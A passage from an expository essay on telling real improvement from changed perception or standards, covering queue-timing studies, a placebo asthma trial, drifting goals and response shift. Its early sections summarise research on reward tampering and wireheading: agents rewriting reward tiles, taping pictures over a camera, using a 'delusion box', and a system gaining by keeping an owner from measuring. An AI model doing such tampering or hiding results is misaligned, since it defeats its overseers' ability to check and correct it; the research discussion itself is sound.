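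If a change lasts, though, waiting does not reveal it. Leaving Bob alone scores 10 whether he judges before or after the point at which the system would influence him. Influencing him scores −100 if he judges beforehand but 100 if he judges afterwards, so the delay makes the influence look better. In the lift example, a later verdict also gives the tenant more time to stop expecting a faster lift.

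Rewarding progress at each step is similar to scoring only the final gap, because the intermediate gaps cancel. Suppose the landlord awards a point for every second removed from the gap and deducts one for every second added. If the gap goes from 60 to 45, then to 20, then to 0, he awards 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. If it first rises from 60 to 80 and then drops to 0, he deducts 20 and awards 80, which also totals 60. In both cases, the total is the starting gap minus the final one. Metoyer uses the same cancellation to show that an agent's initial needs limit the total reward it can collect from relieving its needs. If later points count for less, the total also depends on timing, but it still doesn't show whether W, b or D changed.

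### Reward tampering

In research on artificial agents, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between an agent's reward function, usually a program that turns information about the world into a number, and the information that goes into it. An agent may obtain reward it hasn't earned by changing either one.

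They illustrate both with a grid in which the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles control the reward for each diamond and each rock, and the agent can change these values by standing on the tiles. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both values to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the reward depends on what the agent's camera shows, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with pictures and walking to the goal area. A self-driving car would be doing something similar if it made its GPS report that it had reached its destination and then stopped driving.

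In the lift example, we can treat the tenant's judgement as the reward function, which compares the perceived wait with D. The mirrors change the perceived wait, which is the function's input, so they resemble the pictures on the lens. Persuasion changes D, which is part of the function. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the function's output as changing the function, so the hint about leases would count too.

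The comparison has limits, because a change to the reward function isn't always tampering. In the diamond grid, a user corrects the reward values when the agent visits, as the designer intends. The agent tampers only if it breaks the conditions the designer relied on, for example by walking around the user to avoid a correction. An honest explanation from the engineer may change D as the user's correction changes the reward values, while a threat changes it in a way nobody intended.

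This is why Everitt and colleagues say that a standard Markov decision process cannot show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The model gives the states, actions and rewards, but someone has to add which part of the grid is the reward function and what the designer was assuming. In the lift example, you can't tell from the gap alone which number changed. In the diamond grid, even a full description of what happened can leave open whether a change was legitimate.

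A reward function can also depend on everything the agent has done and observed. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, such a function can reward the agent only for acting that way, so the agent gets nothing for taping pictures to the lens. In the example, the agent gets a reward only if it takes one step up, walks right and then stops. But a designer who can list the correct steps would usually find it easier to program them directly. The method also fails in general against changes to the reward function, because the original function can't penalise the agent once a new one has replaced it. A tenant asked to judge her landlord's methods would have the same difficulty if those methods had changed what she finds acceptable.

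### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined what happens when an agent can control its own inputs by imagining a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At first the box passes observations to the agent unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything it likes. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

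A reinforcement-learning agent with a box that controls the reward it observes would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1. The agent doesn't have to be certain that it has a box. Let p be the probability it assigns to having one, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore try to use the box once p is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

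A goal-seeking agent recognises its goal from observations, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. If the agent can fake the observations in 3 steps but needs 8 to reach the goal, it will use the box if p exceeds 1 in 32. Delay has the same role here as money in the lift example. A prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for predicting its inputs correctly, so it sets the box to produce something easy to predict.

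The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its score rises when observations rule out possible worlds, and it learns little about the world outside the box from inputs it creates itself. An optimal knowledge-seeking agent will therefore not use the box all the time, so a score that depends only on observations doesn't always favour deception. This agent's score differs from the gap because fake observations can't keep raising it for long.

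In the thought experiment, the agent deceives itself by programming the box, whereas the landlord deceives other people and so has less to lose by it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that shares its observations with its reward function has a reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to decide what to do. If the two have separate observations, that reason disappears. The landlord can hang mirrors for the tenants and still keep an accurate record of the waits in his office.

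One proposed solution is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but accepts that it requires an accurate model. It adds that an agent with a bad model will have worse and simpler accidents, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. In the notation used here, errors in the model would take the place of b.

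### Whether such a system has a concept of a problem

Suppose a system's only goal is to maximise −gap − 0.1 × cost. It arguably has a concept of a problem, because the gap in its score is what Gause and Weinberg call a problem. When the system hangs mirrors and the gap closes, the problem has gone away in their sense. Someone who says the system missed the real problem may be using Kepner and Tregoe's definition, which leaves out perception.

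To choose between faster lifts, mirrors and persuasion, a system that plans must also know enough to predict how each will affect the actual wait, the perceived wait and the wait the tenant will accept. It may understand the difference between a faster lift and a more entertaining lobby better than the landlord does.

The objection is that this difference does not affect what the system is trying to achieve. If lifts and mirrors cost the same, the system has no reason to choose one over the other. A tenant who wanted a shorter wait and understood the choice would pick the lifts. She can also discover that a problem she thought was solved had been there all along, but the score does not reflect that discovery. Ring and Orseau similarly describe their agents, except the knowledge-seeking one, as interested "only in some inner value".

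A high score doesn't require understanding, either. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents that could reset their needs, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward for relieving those needs, even though they chose actions almost at random. They had kept their needs low without learning the task, and had probably learned very little about the world that the needs were supposed to make them explore.

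The two cases partly address different questions, since a planner can know that the lifts are still slow without having any reason to act on it. The case against is stronger, because the score can give the system a reason to keep the tenant from finding out. Suppose somebody lends her a stopwatch. If the system has made the lifts faster, she learns that the wait is 30 seconds and the gap stays at zero. If it has hung mirrors, she learns that the wait is 90 seconds, a gap of 30 seconds opens, and the reward falls from −1 to −31. A system that hung mirrors would score higher if she never got the stopwatch.

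## Checking what the owner perceives against the world

To find the tenant's perception error, a judge needs her estimate of the wait and a measurement that doesn't depend on what she says, such as a stopwatch reading. Both have to describe the same quantity, in the same units, on the same occasion. If she says only that the wait was "too slow", the judge has no number to compare with a reading of 90 seconds, and last month's average wait is a poor check on what she says about this morning.

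One pair of numbers gives b at one moment. The judge needs a pair from before and a pair from after to find out whether the wait changed or only the owner's perception of it.

### Timing queues and asking the people in them

Maister offered his ideas about waiting as propositions for others to test, including that occupied time feels shorter than unoccupied time and that uncertain waits feel longer than known ones. Katz and Martin (1989), in *Improving Customer Satisfaction Through the Management of Perceptions of Waiting*, tested both at a branch of the Bank of Boston. Video cameras recorded when each customer joined the queue and when he left it for a teller. Interviewers asked customers how long they thought they had waited and what wait they would consider reasonable. At the end of the day, the researchers found each of those customers on the tape and compared his estimate with his actual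 wait. Earlier researchers had mostly compared estimates with the average wait over some period, which may be far from any one customer's wait.

During the first three days, when nothing in the bank was supposed to be unusual, customers waited 3.6 minutes on average, thought they had waited 4.7, and considered 5.8 reasonable. The average b was therefore +1.1 minutes, but the average customer had no problem in Gause and Weinberg's sense. Individual errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes over the whole study, and many people rounded their answers to five or ten minutes.

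Katz and Martin then hung up an electronic board that showed news and horoscopes. Among people who waited between four and twelve minutes, the average rating on a ten-point scale from boring to interesting rose from 3.8 to 5.6. Their average estimate of the wait stayed at 7.7 minutes. This is evidence against Maister's first proposition, taken literally, since the wait was less boring but seemed just as long. Customers who watched the board for more of their wait overestimated its length less, but they chose how much to watch, so they may already have differed from the others.

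In the last phase, a clock at the entrance to the queue showed the expected wait. The figures below are averages in minutes, again for people who waited between four and twelve.

| | No clock | Clock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wait, W | 6.7 | 6.9 | +0.2 |
| Estimated wait, W + b | 7.7 | 6.7 | −1.0 |
| Perception error, b | +1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Reasonable wait, D | 6.4 | 7.0 | +0.6 |
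| W + b − D | 1.3 | −0.3 | −1.6 |

The video shows that the queue had become slightly slower, though someone who had only people's estimates would think it had become a minute faster. The clock had probably made the estimates more accurate. This is uncertain because the two groups contained only 22 and 32 people, and Katz and Martin call the effect on perception borderline significant. They also left out customers who had not noticed the clock. Satisfaction hardly differed between the groups, at 8.5 and 8.6 out of 10.

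Sometimes the world and the perception of it improve together. *Where Is My Bus?* (Watkins, Ferris and colleagues, 2011) studied Seattle bus riders, some of whom had a phone service that showed when the next bus would come. Only riders without it overestimated their wait, a finding Watkins (2011) also reports in a dissertation. The information cut the perceived wait by 0.7 minutes, or about 13 per cent. Its users also actually waited almost two minutes less than people who relied on the timetable, because they could check before they reached the stop.

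According to the National Academies, a later experiment in Tampa gave some riders the same service for three months, and the usual waits they reported in web surveys fell by nearly two minutes more than those reported by a control group. Nobody timed the waits, so the riders with the service may have waited less or only thought they did.

People don't exaggerate by a fixed percentage, so a judge can't correct their estimates without measuring. In the Twin Cities of Minnesota, 822 passengers estimated an average wait of 6.45 minutes when video showed 5.48, an exaggeration of 18 per cent, according to Streetsblog NYC's *The wait for the bus feels longer if your stop is near* (2017). But beside heavy traffic and in polluted air, a wait of 2.5 minutes seemed like 3.88 (55 per cent too long), and a wait of 10 minutes seemed like 12.13 (21 per cent too long). Trees near the stop reduced the error.

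### Choosing the instrument

The instrument has to measure what the owner cares about. The cameras in the bank stopped timing when a customer reached a teller, which would be too early for someone worried about getting back to work. A tenant's wait for a lift might end when the doors open, or when she reaches her floor.

Some instruments depend on the owner's cooperation. People with asthma can blow into a peak flow meter, which measures how fast they breathe out. *Asthma and Allergy Mobile Apps in 2018* calls the readings "effort dependent" and nearly useless for diagnosis and treatment, but *Exploring and explaining low participation in physical activity among children* suggests using the meters to train people who underestimate their symptoms. Both could be right, since a rough reading may be enough to show someone she has missed a large change. The danger for a judge is that a patient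 who believes she is well may blow harder than one who believes she is ill, so the reading partly reflects her opinion.

Who takes the measurement also matters. A contractor can make the lifts look faster by timing them on a quiet afternoon. An owner has no reason to cheat herself, but she may not know what to look for. In *Objective Assessment of Adherence and Inhaler Technique among Asthma and COPD Patients*, researchers used an electronic device to monitor how patients used their inhalers. One patient, who had used an inhaler for ten years, was shocked to learn from the recordings that the technique had been wrong every time.

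Perceptions can also lag behind the world. Katz and Martin describe an earlier study of a Boston subway line where construction had upset passengers' perceptions of the service, although the trains still ran to their usual schedule. The study concluded that riders quickly sense a decline but are much slower to notice when it has been fixed. So a judge who questions the tenant the day after the landlord installs faster lifts may hear that the wait is still two minutes. If the stopwatch shows 30 seconds, b has risen to +90 and the landlord should wait before he spends more on the lifts. Asking too late can also give a misleading answer. Katz and Martin interviewed people after they had seen a teller, and suspected that by then some were rating the teller instead of the queue.

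Measuring something can change it. The system that calculated the expected waits for the bank's clock also flashed a light whenever a teller was free, so customers stepped forward sooner, the tellers had less idle time and the queues got shorter. Katz and Martin thought this was their largest source of error, even though the system was running in all three phases. A contractor whose work is being judged can also distort the measurements on purpose, by running the lifts at full speed whenever it sees someone with a stopwatch. Someone the contractor does not pay should therefore take the readings, without announcing when.

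### Buttons that do nothing

Somebody else may control the owner's way of checking. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion* describes office thermostats that have no effect on the heating or cooling. Estimates of the share of office thermostats that do nothing range from a few per cent to most of them. Some buildings have installed white-noise generators, so that a worker who turns the dial hears what sounds like a fan starting up.

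New York has about 100 pedestrian-crossing buttons that work and close to 1,000 that do nothing. The city installed them from the 1960s onwards, and heavier traffic and automatic signals have since made most of them obsolete. Removing the ones that don't work would cost millions. Many "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing for ordinary passengers either.

A pedestrian may know to the second how long a light took to change and still believe, falsely, that pressing the button made it quicker. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare waits when she pressed with waits when she didn't, perhaps tossing a coin at each red light to decide. She would also have to do this at different times of day, because some buttons in London and Hong Kong work only at certain hours. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a working button does nothing. A reader of the article wrote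 that most of the buttons in Pittsburgh are real, and that visitors who don't press them never get a signal and end up hurrying across in front of cars.

The psychologist Ellen Langer, who wrote about the "illusion of control" in 1975, defends the dead buttons. She argues that someone who presses one is paying attention to the crossing, and so is less likely to miss the change of light and step out late. If she is right, a dead button still changes the world by making the street a little safer, though that isn't the change the sign promises. Another reader objected that people who walk with difficulty may struggle to reach a button that can't help them. All this is reported practice and opinion, and the article includes no measurements of whether people who press a dead button think they waited less, or mind waiting less, than people who have no button.

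### The asthma trial

*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared patients' measured lung function with how much better they said they felt after real and sham treatments. Nobody seems to have made this kind of comparison for the buttons.

The researchers screened 79 people and enrolled 46 with mild to moderate asthma, all of whom had responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways. Thirty-nine finished the study. Each made twelve visits, in three blocks of four, with 3 to 7 days between visits. In each block, the patient received albuterol from an inhaler, an inhaler with no drug, sham acupuncture and no treatment, one per visit and in random order. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which inhaler contained the drug. Before visits, patients stopped taking their usual airway-opening drugs, short-acting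 ones for at least 8 hours and long-acting ones for at least 24.

The researchers used a spirometer to measure FEV1, the amount of air a person can force out in one second. They took a reading before the treatment and then every 20 minutes for two hours. They also asked patients to rate their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and multiplied the answer by ten to get a percentage.

| Treatment | Average rise in FEV1 | Visits on which FEV1 rose by 12% or more | Improvement patients reported | Patients who thought the treatment was real |
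|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 18% | 21% | – |

A judge who had only the patients' reports would conclude that all three treatments worked about equally well. The five-point difference between the two inhalers could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). If the empty inhaler were cheaper, this judge would recommend it. The spirometer shows that only albuterol opened the airways.

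The visits without treatment matter just as much, because lung function varies from hour to hour and people feel better or worse for many reasons. Without those visits, even a judge with a spirometer might have credited the placebo inhaler with the whole 7.5 per cent rise in FEV1, when 7.1 points would have happened anyway. After subtracting the no-treatment figures, albuterol improved airflow by 13 points and reported symptoms by 29, while the placebo inhaler improved airflow by 0.4 points and reported symptoms by 24.

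The trial shows that patients' reports hardly depended on whether their airways had opened. We can't compute b from its figures. A 20 per cent rise in airflow and a 50 per cent improvement in symptoms are in different units, so it would be wrong to say that patients exaggerated by 30 points.

We also don't know whether the patients felt what they reported. Some may have wanted to please the researchers. Wechsler and colleagues think this unlikely, because patients reported some improvement even on visits without treatment. The argument is reasonable, but politeness could still explain part of the difference between 21 and 45. The researchers also had to invent their own scale, which could not record that a patient felt worse, and they did not ask about symptoms before each treatment. They called the trial a pilot and wanted others to repeat it.

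### When the problem is an experience

Wechsler and colleagues concluded that doctors should rely more on objective measurements when treating asthma. Daniel Moerman, an anthropologist, disagreed in the accompanying editorial. As MDedge's *Asthma Patients’ Perceptions Contradict Objective Treatment Responses* reports, he pointed out that these patients had sought help because they were wheezing and felt suffocated, not because their FEV1 was low. He thought the outcomes patients prefer should outweigh the doctor's judgement for conditions that people know by their symptoms.

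If the feeling of suffocation is the whole problem, then W is that feeling, just as W was the feeling of cold for someone who still shivered after reading the thermostat. Patients reported that the placebo inhaler reduced the feeling about as much as the drug did. In this case the distinction between changing reality and changing perception disappears, as it did with the news board at the bank for any customer who minded the boredom.

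Even an estimate in minutes may partly reflect how the wait felt. Andrew Guthrie, who worked on the Twin Cities research, says in the Center for Transportation Studies' *Transit shelters and other amenities affect perceived wait times* that waiting time is a convenient way to measure "how burdened a waiter feels". A passenger who says "ten minutes" on a noisy, unsheltered corner may mean that the wait was horrible. A judge who wants to know how long she thinks she actually waited could offer a small prize for the closest guess.

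Science-Based Medicine severely criticised Moerman's editorial, and took the trial to show that asthma patients' own assessments are a poor guide to how well their lungs are working. Poor lung function matters even to patients who feel fine. A recent review, *Asthma*, associates poor perception of narrowed airways with a greater risk of severe attacks, because people may recognise the danger too late to follow their treatment plans. Moerman is right about what brings patients to the doctor, but most presumably want to avoid an attack as well as get relief. A placebo may relieve discomfort without reducing that danger, or may increase the danger if a patient who feels better puts off taking the drug.

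Illnesses differ in how closely a patient's symptoms match what a test can measure. Jewish Journal's *The Power of Placebo* contrasts high blood pressure, which has no symptoms, with migraine, which has no objective findings. A patient therefore needs a measurement to learn whether her blood pressure is high, but no test can show that she is wrong about having a headache.

### What the owner would still object to

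We can find out which quantity matters by asking what the owner would still object to if she knew everything, including what the instrument shows, what the remedy did and did not do, and what is likely to happen next. If she would object to nothing, the problem was the experience, which has gone. If she would object to the instrument's reading, that reading belongs in W, and any difference between it and her belief is perception error.

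The bank almost ran this test by accident. Customers could see both the news board and the queue, so nobody was deceived. After Katz and Martin took the board down, many customers said they wished the bank would put it back, so boredom was at least part of what had bothered them. But some who liked the board were still annoyed that so few tellers were open at lunchtime, and more news would not have fixed that.

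An asthma patient in the trial would need to be told that the inhaler was empty, that her airways were as narrow as they would have been without it, and that people who don't notice such narrowing are at greater risk of a severe attack. She would probably then ask for the drug. A migraine patient whose pain has gone, and who learns that nothing dangerous caused it, may have nothing left to ask for, though she may resent having been given a dummy pill without being told.

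The same remedy can pass the test for one person and fail it for another. Isegoria's *Waiting is torture* repeats a story about an airport where passengers complained about waiting for their luggage. The airport moved the arrival gates so that people had to walk six times as far to reach their bags, and complaints fell almost to zero. A passenger who hated standing at the carousel might still be content after hearing the full story, but one with a taxi waiting outside would point out that she left the airport no earlier.

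Telling the owner everything can spoil the test. If a patient's relief depends on believing in the inhaler, the truth may bring the suffocation back, and she will then object to a feeling that the explanation caused. It is safer to ask a hypothetical question before treatment starts: "If you felt much better but your airways were no wider, would you want anything more?" Even then, the answer may not match what the person wants. A tenant who fears for her lease may say she has no objection to mirrors, so somebody other than the landlord should ask her.

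When the test shows that only the experience matters, the judge has to rely on the owner's report, because no instrument can measure an experience such as pain independently. But the judge can ask during the experience instead of weeks later, hide the answers from whoever supplied the remedy, and compare them with the answers of people who received nothing. In the asthma trial, the comparison with untreated patients reduced the placebo inhaler's apparent benefit from 45 points to 24.

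## Checking whether the owner's standards or wants have moved

A judge who has timed the lift and asked the tenant how long she thinks she waited knows W and b. To work out the gap, he also needs D, the longest wait she will accept. Last year's figure for D may be out of date, because standards can fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower them.

### How a standard erodes

In a newspaper column, Meadows (1991) called this pattern "drift to low performance". Her own jogging target had fallen from six miles to four, then two, then zero. Not long before, she wrote, a federal deficit of $100 billion would have been shameful enough to topple an American administration. The deficit for 1991 was going to exceed $300 billion, and people hardly mentioned it. Meadows argued that each slip makes the next one easier, because people used to a lower standard stop believing that anything better is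 possible.

In system dynamics, which models how feedback and delays affect how organisations behave, this is usually called "drifting goals" or "eroding goals". isee systems' *Drifting Goals* (2016) traces the pattern to Peter Senge's book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). A gap between the goal and the current situation prompts people to improve the situation, but their efforts take time to work, and meanwhile the gap puts pressure on them to adjust the goal.

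Suppose the tenant waits 90 seconds for the lift, perceives this accurately, and will accept 60. Each month her standard moves 20 per cent of the way towards the actual wait. This leaves 80 per cent of the previous month's gap, so after n months the gap is 30 × 0.8ⁿ seconds.

| Month | Actual wait, W | Accepted wait, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 90 | 66 | 24 |
| 3 | 90 | 74.6 | 15.4 |
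| 6 | 90 | 82.1 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 90 | 87.9 | 2.1 |

After six months the gap is about 8 seconds, though the lift is no faster. If the landlord needs those six months to get a new motor, there may be so few complaints by the time it arrives that he sends it back.

Drift also limits what a repair achieves when both happen together. Suppose the landlord removes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month by tuning the lifts, while the tenant's standard still moves by 20 per cent of it. The gap now shrinks by 30 per cent a month, faster than before, but the repairs close only a third of it. The wait therefore settles at 80 seconds, which the tenant has come to accept. If her standard had stayed at 60, the same monthly effort would have taken longer but brought the wait down to 60.

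These rates are invented and Meadows's cases are anecdotes, so we can't use either to estimate how fast real standards move. But they suggest that we could detect the movement by writing the standard down with a date and comparing today's performance with it. After a year, the lift in the table is still 30 seconds too slow by the original 60-second standard.

People whose standards have not moved can also reveal the change. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives the teaching example of Western Foods, a maker of potato snacks that cut costs by speeding up its production lines and changing how it cooked and stored the food. Sales began to slip, and for years the managers blamed changing eating habits. When they asked customers, they learned that the snacks tasted worse. Quality had first fallen below the company's own standard more than ten years earlier, and the managers'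 standard had fallen with it, but customers still expected the earlier quality.

Meadows's remedy of holding goals absolute, whatever the current results, is too strict as a general rule. The Systems Thinker accepts that lowering a misdirected goal is sometimes wise, and calls telling such adjustments from erosion the key challenge. According to another of its articles, a warning sign is that people set targets by past performance instead of by an absolute standard or something external, such as what customers require. Keeping the old figure on file still lets people change the goal, but somebody has to notice and explain the change.

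### Standards that nobody wrote down

Few people write down how much pain or tiredness they consider normal. Researchers ask people to rate their pain or tiredness, and a rating may change because the person's condition has changed or because she is judging it by a different standard.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to research on organisations. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski distinguished two kinds of change that a simple comparison of ratings would miss. In "beta change", people recalibrate part of the scale while their idea of what it measures stays the same. In "gamma change", they come to think differently about what it measures.

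Howard and colleagues introduced the term "response shift" in education research in 1979. They studied a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the programme had changed participants' standard of what counts as dogmatic.

The idea entered health research about three decades ago, when Breetvelt and Van Dam noticed that people with cancer often rated their quality of life no lower than healthy people did, according to *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* (Sprangers, Sajobi and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that the patients had adapted and now judged their well-being by a different standard. In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz combined the earlier definitions and added a third element. They defined response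 shift as a change in the meaning of someone's self-evaluation, caused by a change in internal standards (recalibration), values (reprioritization), or how the person defines what she is rating (reconceptualization).

Vanier and colleagues narrowed this in 2021. They say that response shift occurs when the change in what researchers intend to measure, such as quality of life, does not fully explain the change in the score. In symbols, there is response shift if

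ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables),

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are distributions of the change in scores. Imagine many patients whose quality of life has fallen by the same amount. If those who have adapted to their illness report a smaller fall than those who have not, knowing who has adapted helps to predict the scores, and the two distributions differ. Under this definition, recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization are no longer kinds of response shift but ways in which it can come about.

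### Where these types fit among the three routes

Response shift only partly overlaps with a change in D. The examples in the table come from Vanier and colleagues.

| Type | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | After the agony of renal colic, a patient rates unchanged back pain 3 out of 10 instead of 5 | The number she gives to the same pain, and possibly D |
| Reprioritization | After a car crash leaves lasting damage to movement, relationships matter more to a patient's quality of life than physical functioning | How much each quantity counts |
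| Reconceptualization | After depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health | Which quantity W and D measure |

Suppose the patient with back pain had said she could live with a 3. A judge who compares her ratings with that figure will find a gap of 2 before the colic and none afterwards, but she would circle the same 3 in either of two cases. In the first, she only has a worse pain in mind as the top of the scale. Her back hurts as much as before and she wants relief as much as before, so W, b and D are unchanged and the error is in the report (e). In the second, the colic has persuaded her that her back is not so bad and she can put up with it, so D has risen and the gap really has closed.

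The dogmatism programme might have changed perception instead. Suppose a participant's dogmatism was 60 on some ideal scale, but he thought it was 40. If the programme reduced it to 50 and also taught him to see himself accurately, his rating would rise from 40 to 50 although his dogmatism had fallen by 10. The error in his perception, b, would have gone from −20 to zero. A change in his internal standard would produce the same ratings, so we cannot tell from them which happened.

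Conversely, someone's wants can change without any response shift in Vanier and colleagues' sense. A patient who can no longer run might stop wanting to, and become happier. If researchers are measuring happiness, her higher score reflects a real change in it, which Vanier and colleagues deliberately don't count as response shift. By Gause and Weinberg's definition, though, her problem went away because her desire changed. So a study that finds no response shift doesn't show that the patients still want what they wanted before.

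Researchers disagree about whether response shift is an error. Sprangers and colleagues report that Ubel, Peeters and Smith proposed dropping the term in 2010 because it lumped different things together. Rapkin and Schwartz (2021), in *What should progress in response-shift research look like?*, object to calling it bias, since patients may have good reasons for seeing their lives differently and doctors are in no privileged position to correct them. Their objection is persuasive when the patient's values have changed, but less so for the renal colic if only the meaning of a 10 changed.

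### Asking people to rate the past again

Howard and colleagues' remedy was the "then-test". Participants rate themselves before and after a treatment. Straight after the second rating, they rate their earlier state again, making a fresh judgement instead of trying to remember their old answer. The method assumes that people apply the same standard to both ratings they make after the treatment.

Suppose a patient rates her fatigue at 40 out of 100 both before and after chemotherapy. She then re-rates her earlier fatigue at 25.

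| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 40 − 40 | 0 |
| Change by today's standard | 40 − 25 | +15 |
| Movement of the standard | 25 − 40 | −15 |

The ordinary comparison shows no change, since she rated her tiredness 40 both times. According to the then-test, she is 15 points more tired but has got so used to tiredness that she would now rate her earlier level 25 instead of 40.

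Rees, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, used the method with 55 men in south-west England and 43 of their partners. An interviewer visited them at home within a week of the diagnosis, and again three and six months later. At each later visit, they also re-rated how they had been at the previous visit. These are the average scores for distress about the cancer, where higher means more distress.

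| Group and period | Start | End | Start, re-rated | Ordinary change | Change using the re-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, months 0–3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Patients, months 3–6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Partners, months 0–3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 9.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Partners, months 3–6 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | +0.7 | −1.8 |

In the last row, the choice of method reverses the conclusion. The ordinary comparison suggests that the partners became slightly more distressed, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06), while the then-test suggests that they became much less distressed.

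Faulty memory could produce the same pattern. Rees and colleagues kept the interval to three months to limit this. They also cited a study of stroke patients by Ahmed and colleagues that included a memory checklist. Patients with good memories showed large response shifts, and a control group without strokes did not lower their ratings of their past in hindsight as the patients did. If forgetting alone were responsible, the controls should have lowered theirs too.

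A more troublesome objection is that people may infer their past from a theory of how they must have changed. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people recall how they used to be by starting with how they are now and adjusting for the change they expect. Someone who has learned nothing from a course may therefore decide that she must have been worse at the start. In the fatigue example, the patient may be exactly as tired as she was before chemotherapy. If she believes that chemotherapy makes everybody tired, she may infer that she used to be at 25, which would produce the same three numbers.

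The stroke study does not settle this, because the controls had not had a stroke and had no reason to think they had changed. A better comparison would be people who expect a change but have not had one, such as patients on a sham treatment. If they also lower their ratings of the past, expectation is at least part of the explanation. The prostate cancer figures also give some reason for suspicion, because the patients' improvement, calculated from the re-ratings, is 2.2 points in both periods. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if people simply assumed they had been a couple of points worse at the last visit.

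Rees and colleagues also worried that patients might rate their earlier state as worse than it was, either to please their doctors or because they felt treatment ought to have helped. A man who says after three months that he was more distressed than he admitted could be right. If so, he has corrected his perception of his earlier state, and his standard has not changed.

Researchers disagree about whether faulty recall is a rival explanation to response shift or a sign of it. Howard and colleagues thought that researchers had to rule it out. According to Vanier and colleagues, Collins and colleagues (1985) took it as a sign of response shift, since we shouldn't expect people who now use the scale differently to reproduce their old answers. But people also forget things when their standards haven't changed, so poor recall alone is weak evidence of response shift.

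### Asking what matters

Reprioritization can raise a person's overall quality-of-life score even if nothing in their life has improved. Suppose a patient rates her physical functioning at 30 out of 100 and her relationships at 80. At first, physical functioning counts for 70 per cent of her overall score and relationships for 30 per cent, so the score is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45. A year later, her physical functioning and relationships are unchanged but the weights have swapped, so the score is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 80 = 65.

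To detect a change in people's priorities, researchers ask them to rate or rank the importance of each part of their lives, and ask again later. A more open method is the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life. Each person names the five areas that matter most to her, rates how well each is going, and divides 100 points among them by importance. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

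*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) points out a problem with the fixed total of 100 points. If work stops mattering to someone who has retired, she has to give its points to other areas, so her family will seem to have become more important even if she cares about them as much as before. Rating each area separately avoids this. People may also leave out an area because they forgot it, or because it has improved and no longer worries them. A judge should show them their old list before concluding that their values have changed.

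### Rating somebody else

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person whom everyone rates on the same scale. Because the description stays the same, any change in the ratings must come from the raters.

Suppose the chemotherapy patient reads about a woman who has to sit down for five minutes after climbing one flight of stairs. Before treatment, she rates this woman's fatigue at 60. Afterwards she rates it at 45, while still rating her own at 40. Her standard seems to have moved by 15 points, so by her old standard she would now be at about 55. This agrees with the then-test but doesn't require her to remember how she used to feel.

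The correction works only if she judges the imaginary woman as strictly as she judges herself, and if the whole scale has moved by the same amount. Sébille and colleagues add that people who rate a condition they haven't experienced may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the description. A patient who had never been exhausted might have thought that resting on the stairs sounded dreadful, and since learned that it isn't. That changes what she knows, and may or may not change what she will accept for herself.

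The wording also determines what a vignette can detect. Asking "How tired is this woman?" mostly tests how the patient uses the scale, while asking "How good or bad would it be to live like this?" tests what she values. Sébille and colleagues accordingly list vignettes as a test of reprioritization. A judge who wants to know about D could ask the patient whether she would be content to be as tired as the woman on the stairs.

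### Comparing a questionnaire with itself

Researchers can also look for response shift in ordinary questionnaire data, without asking any extra questions. They assume that the answers to several items reflect one underlying quantity, such as fatigue, and write each answer as

answer = τ + λF + error,

where F is the person's fatigue, λ is how strongly the item depends on it, and τ is where the answers start when F is zero. They then test whether τ and λ are the same at both times. A change in τ counts as recalibration and a change in λ as reprioritization. If λ is zero at one time and not at the other, the item has entered or left people's idea of fatigue, which counts as reconceptualization.

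Suppose four items each have a λ of 1. Between two visits, the average answer rises by 10 points on three items and stays the same on the fourth. In the model, the common rise is attributed to fatigue and τ for the fourth item falls by 10, so people seem to have become more tolerant of what that item covers.

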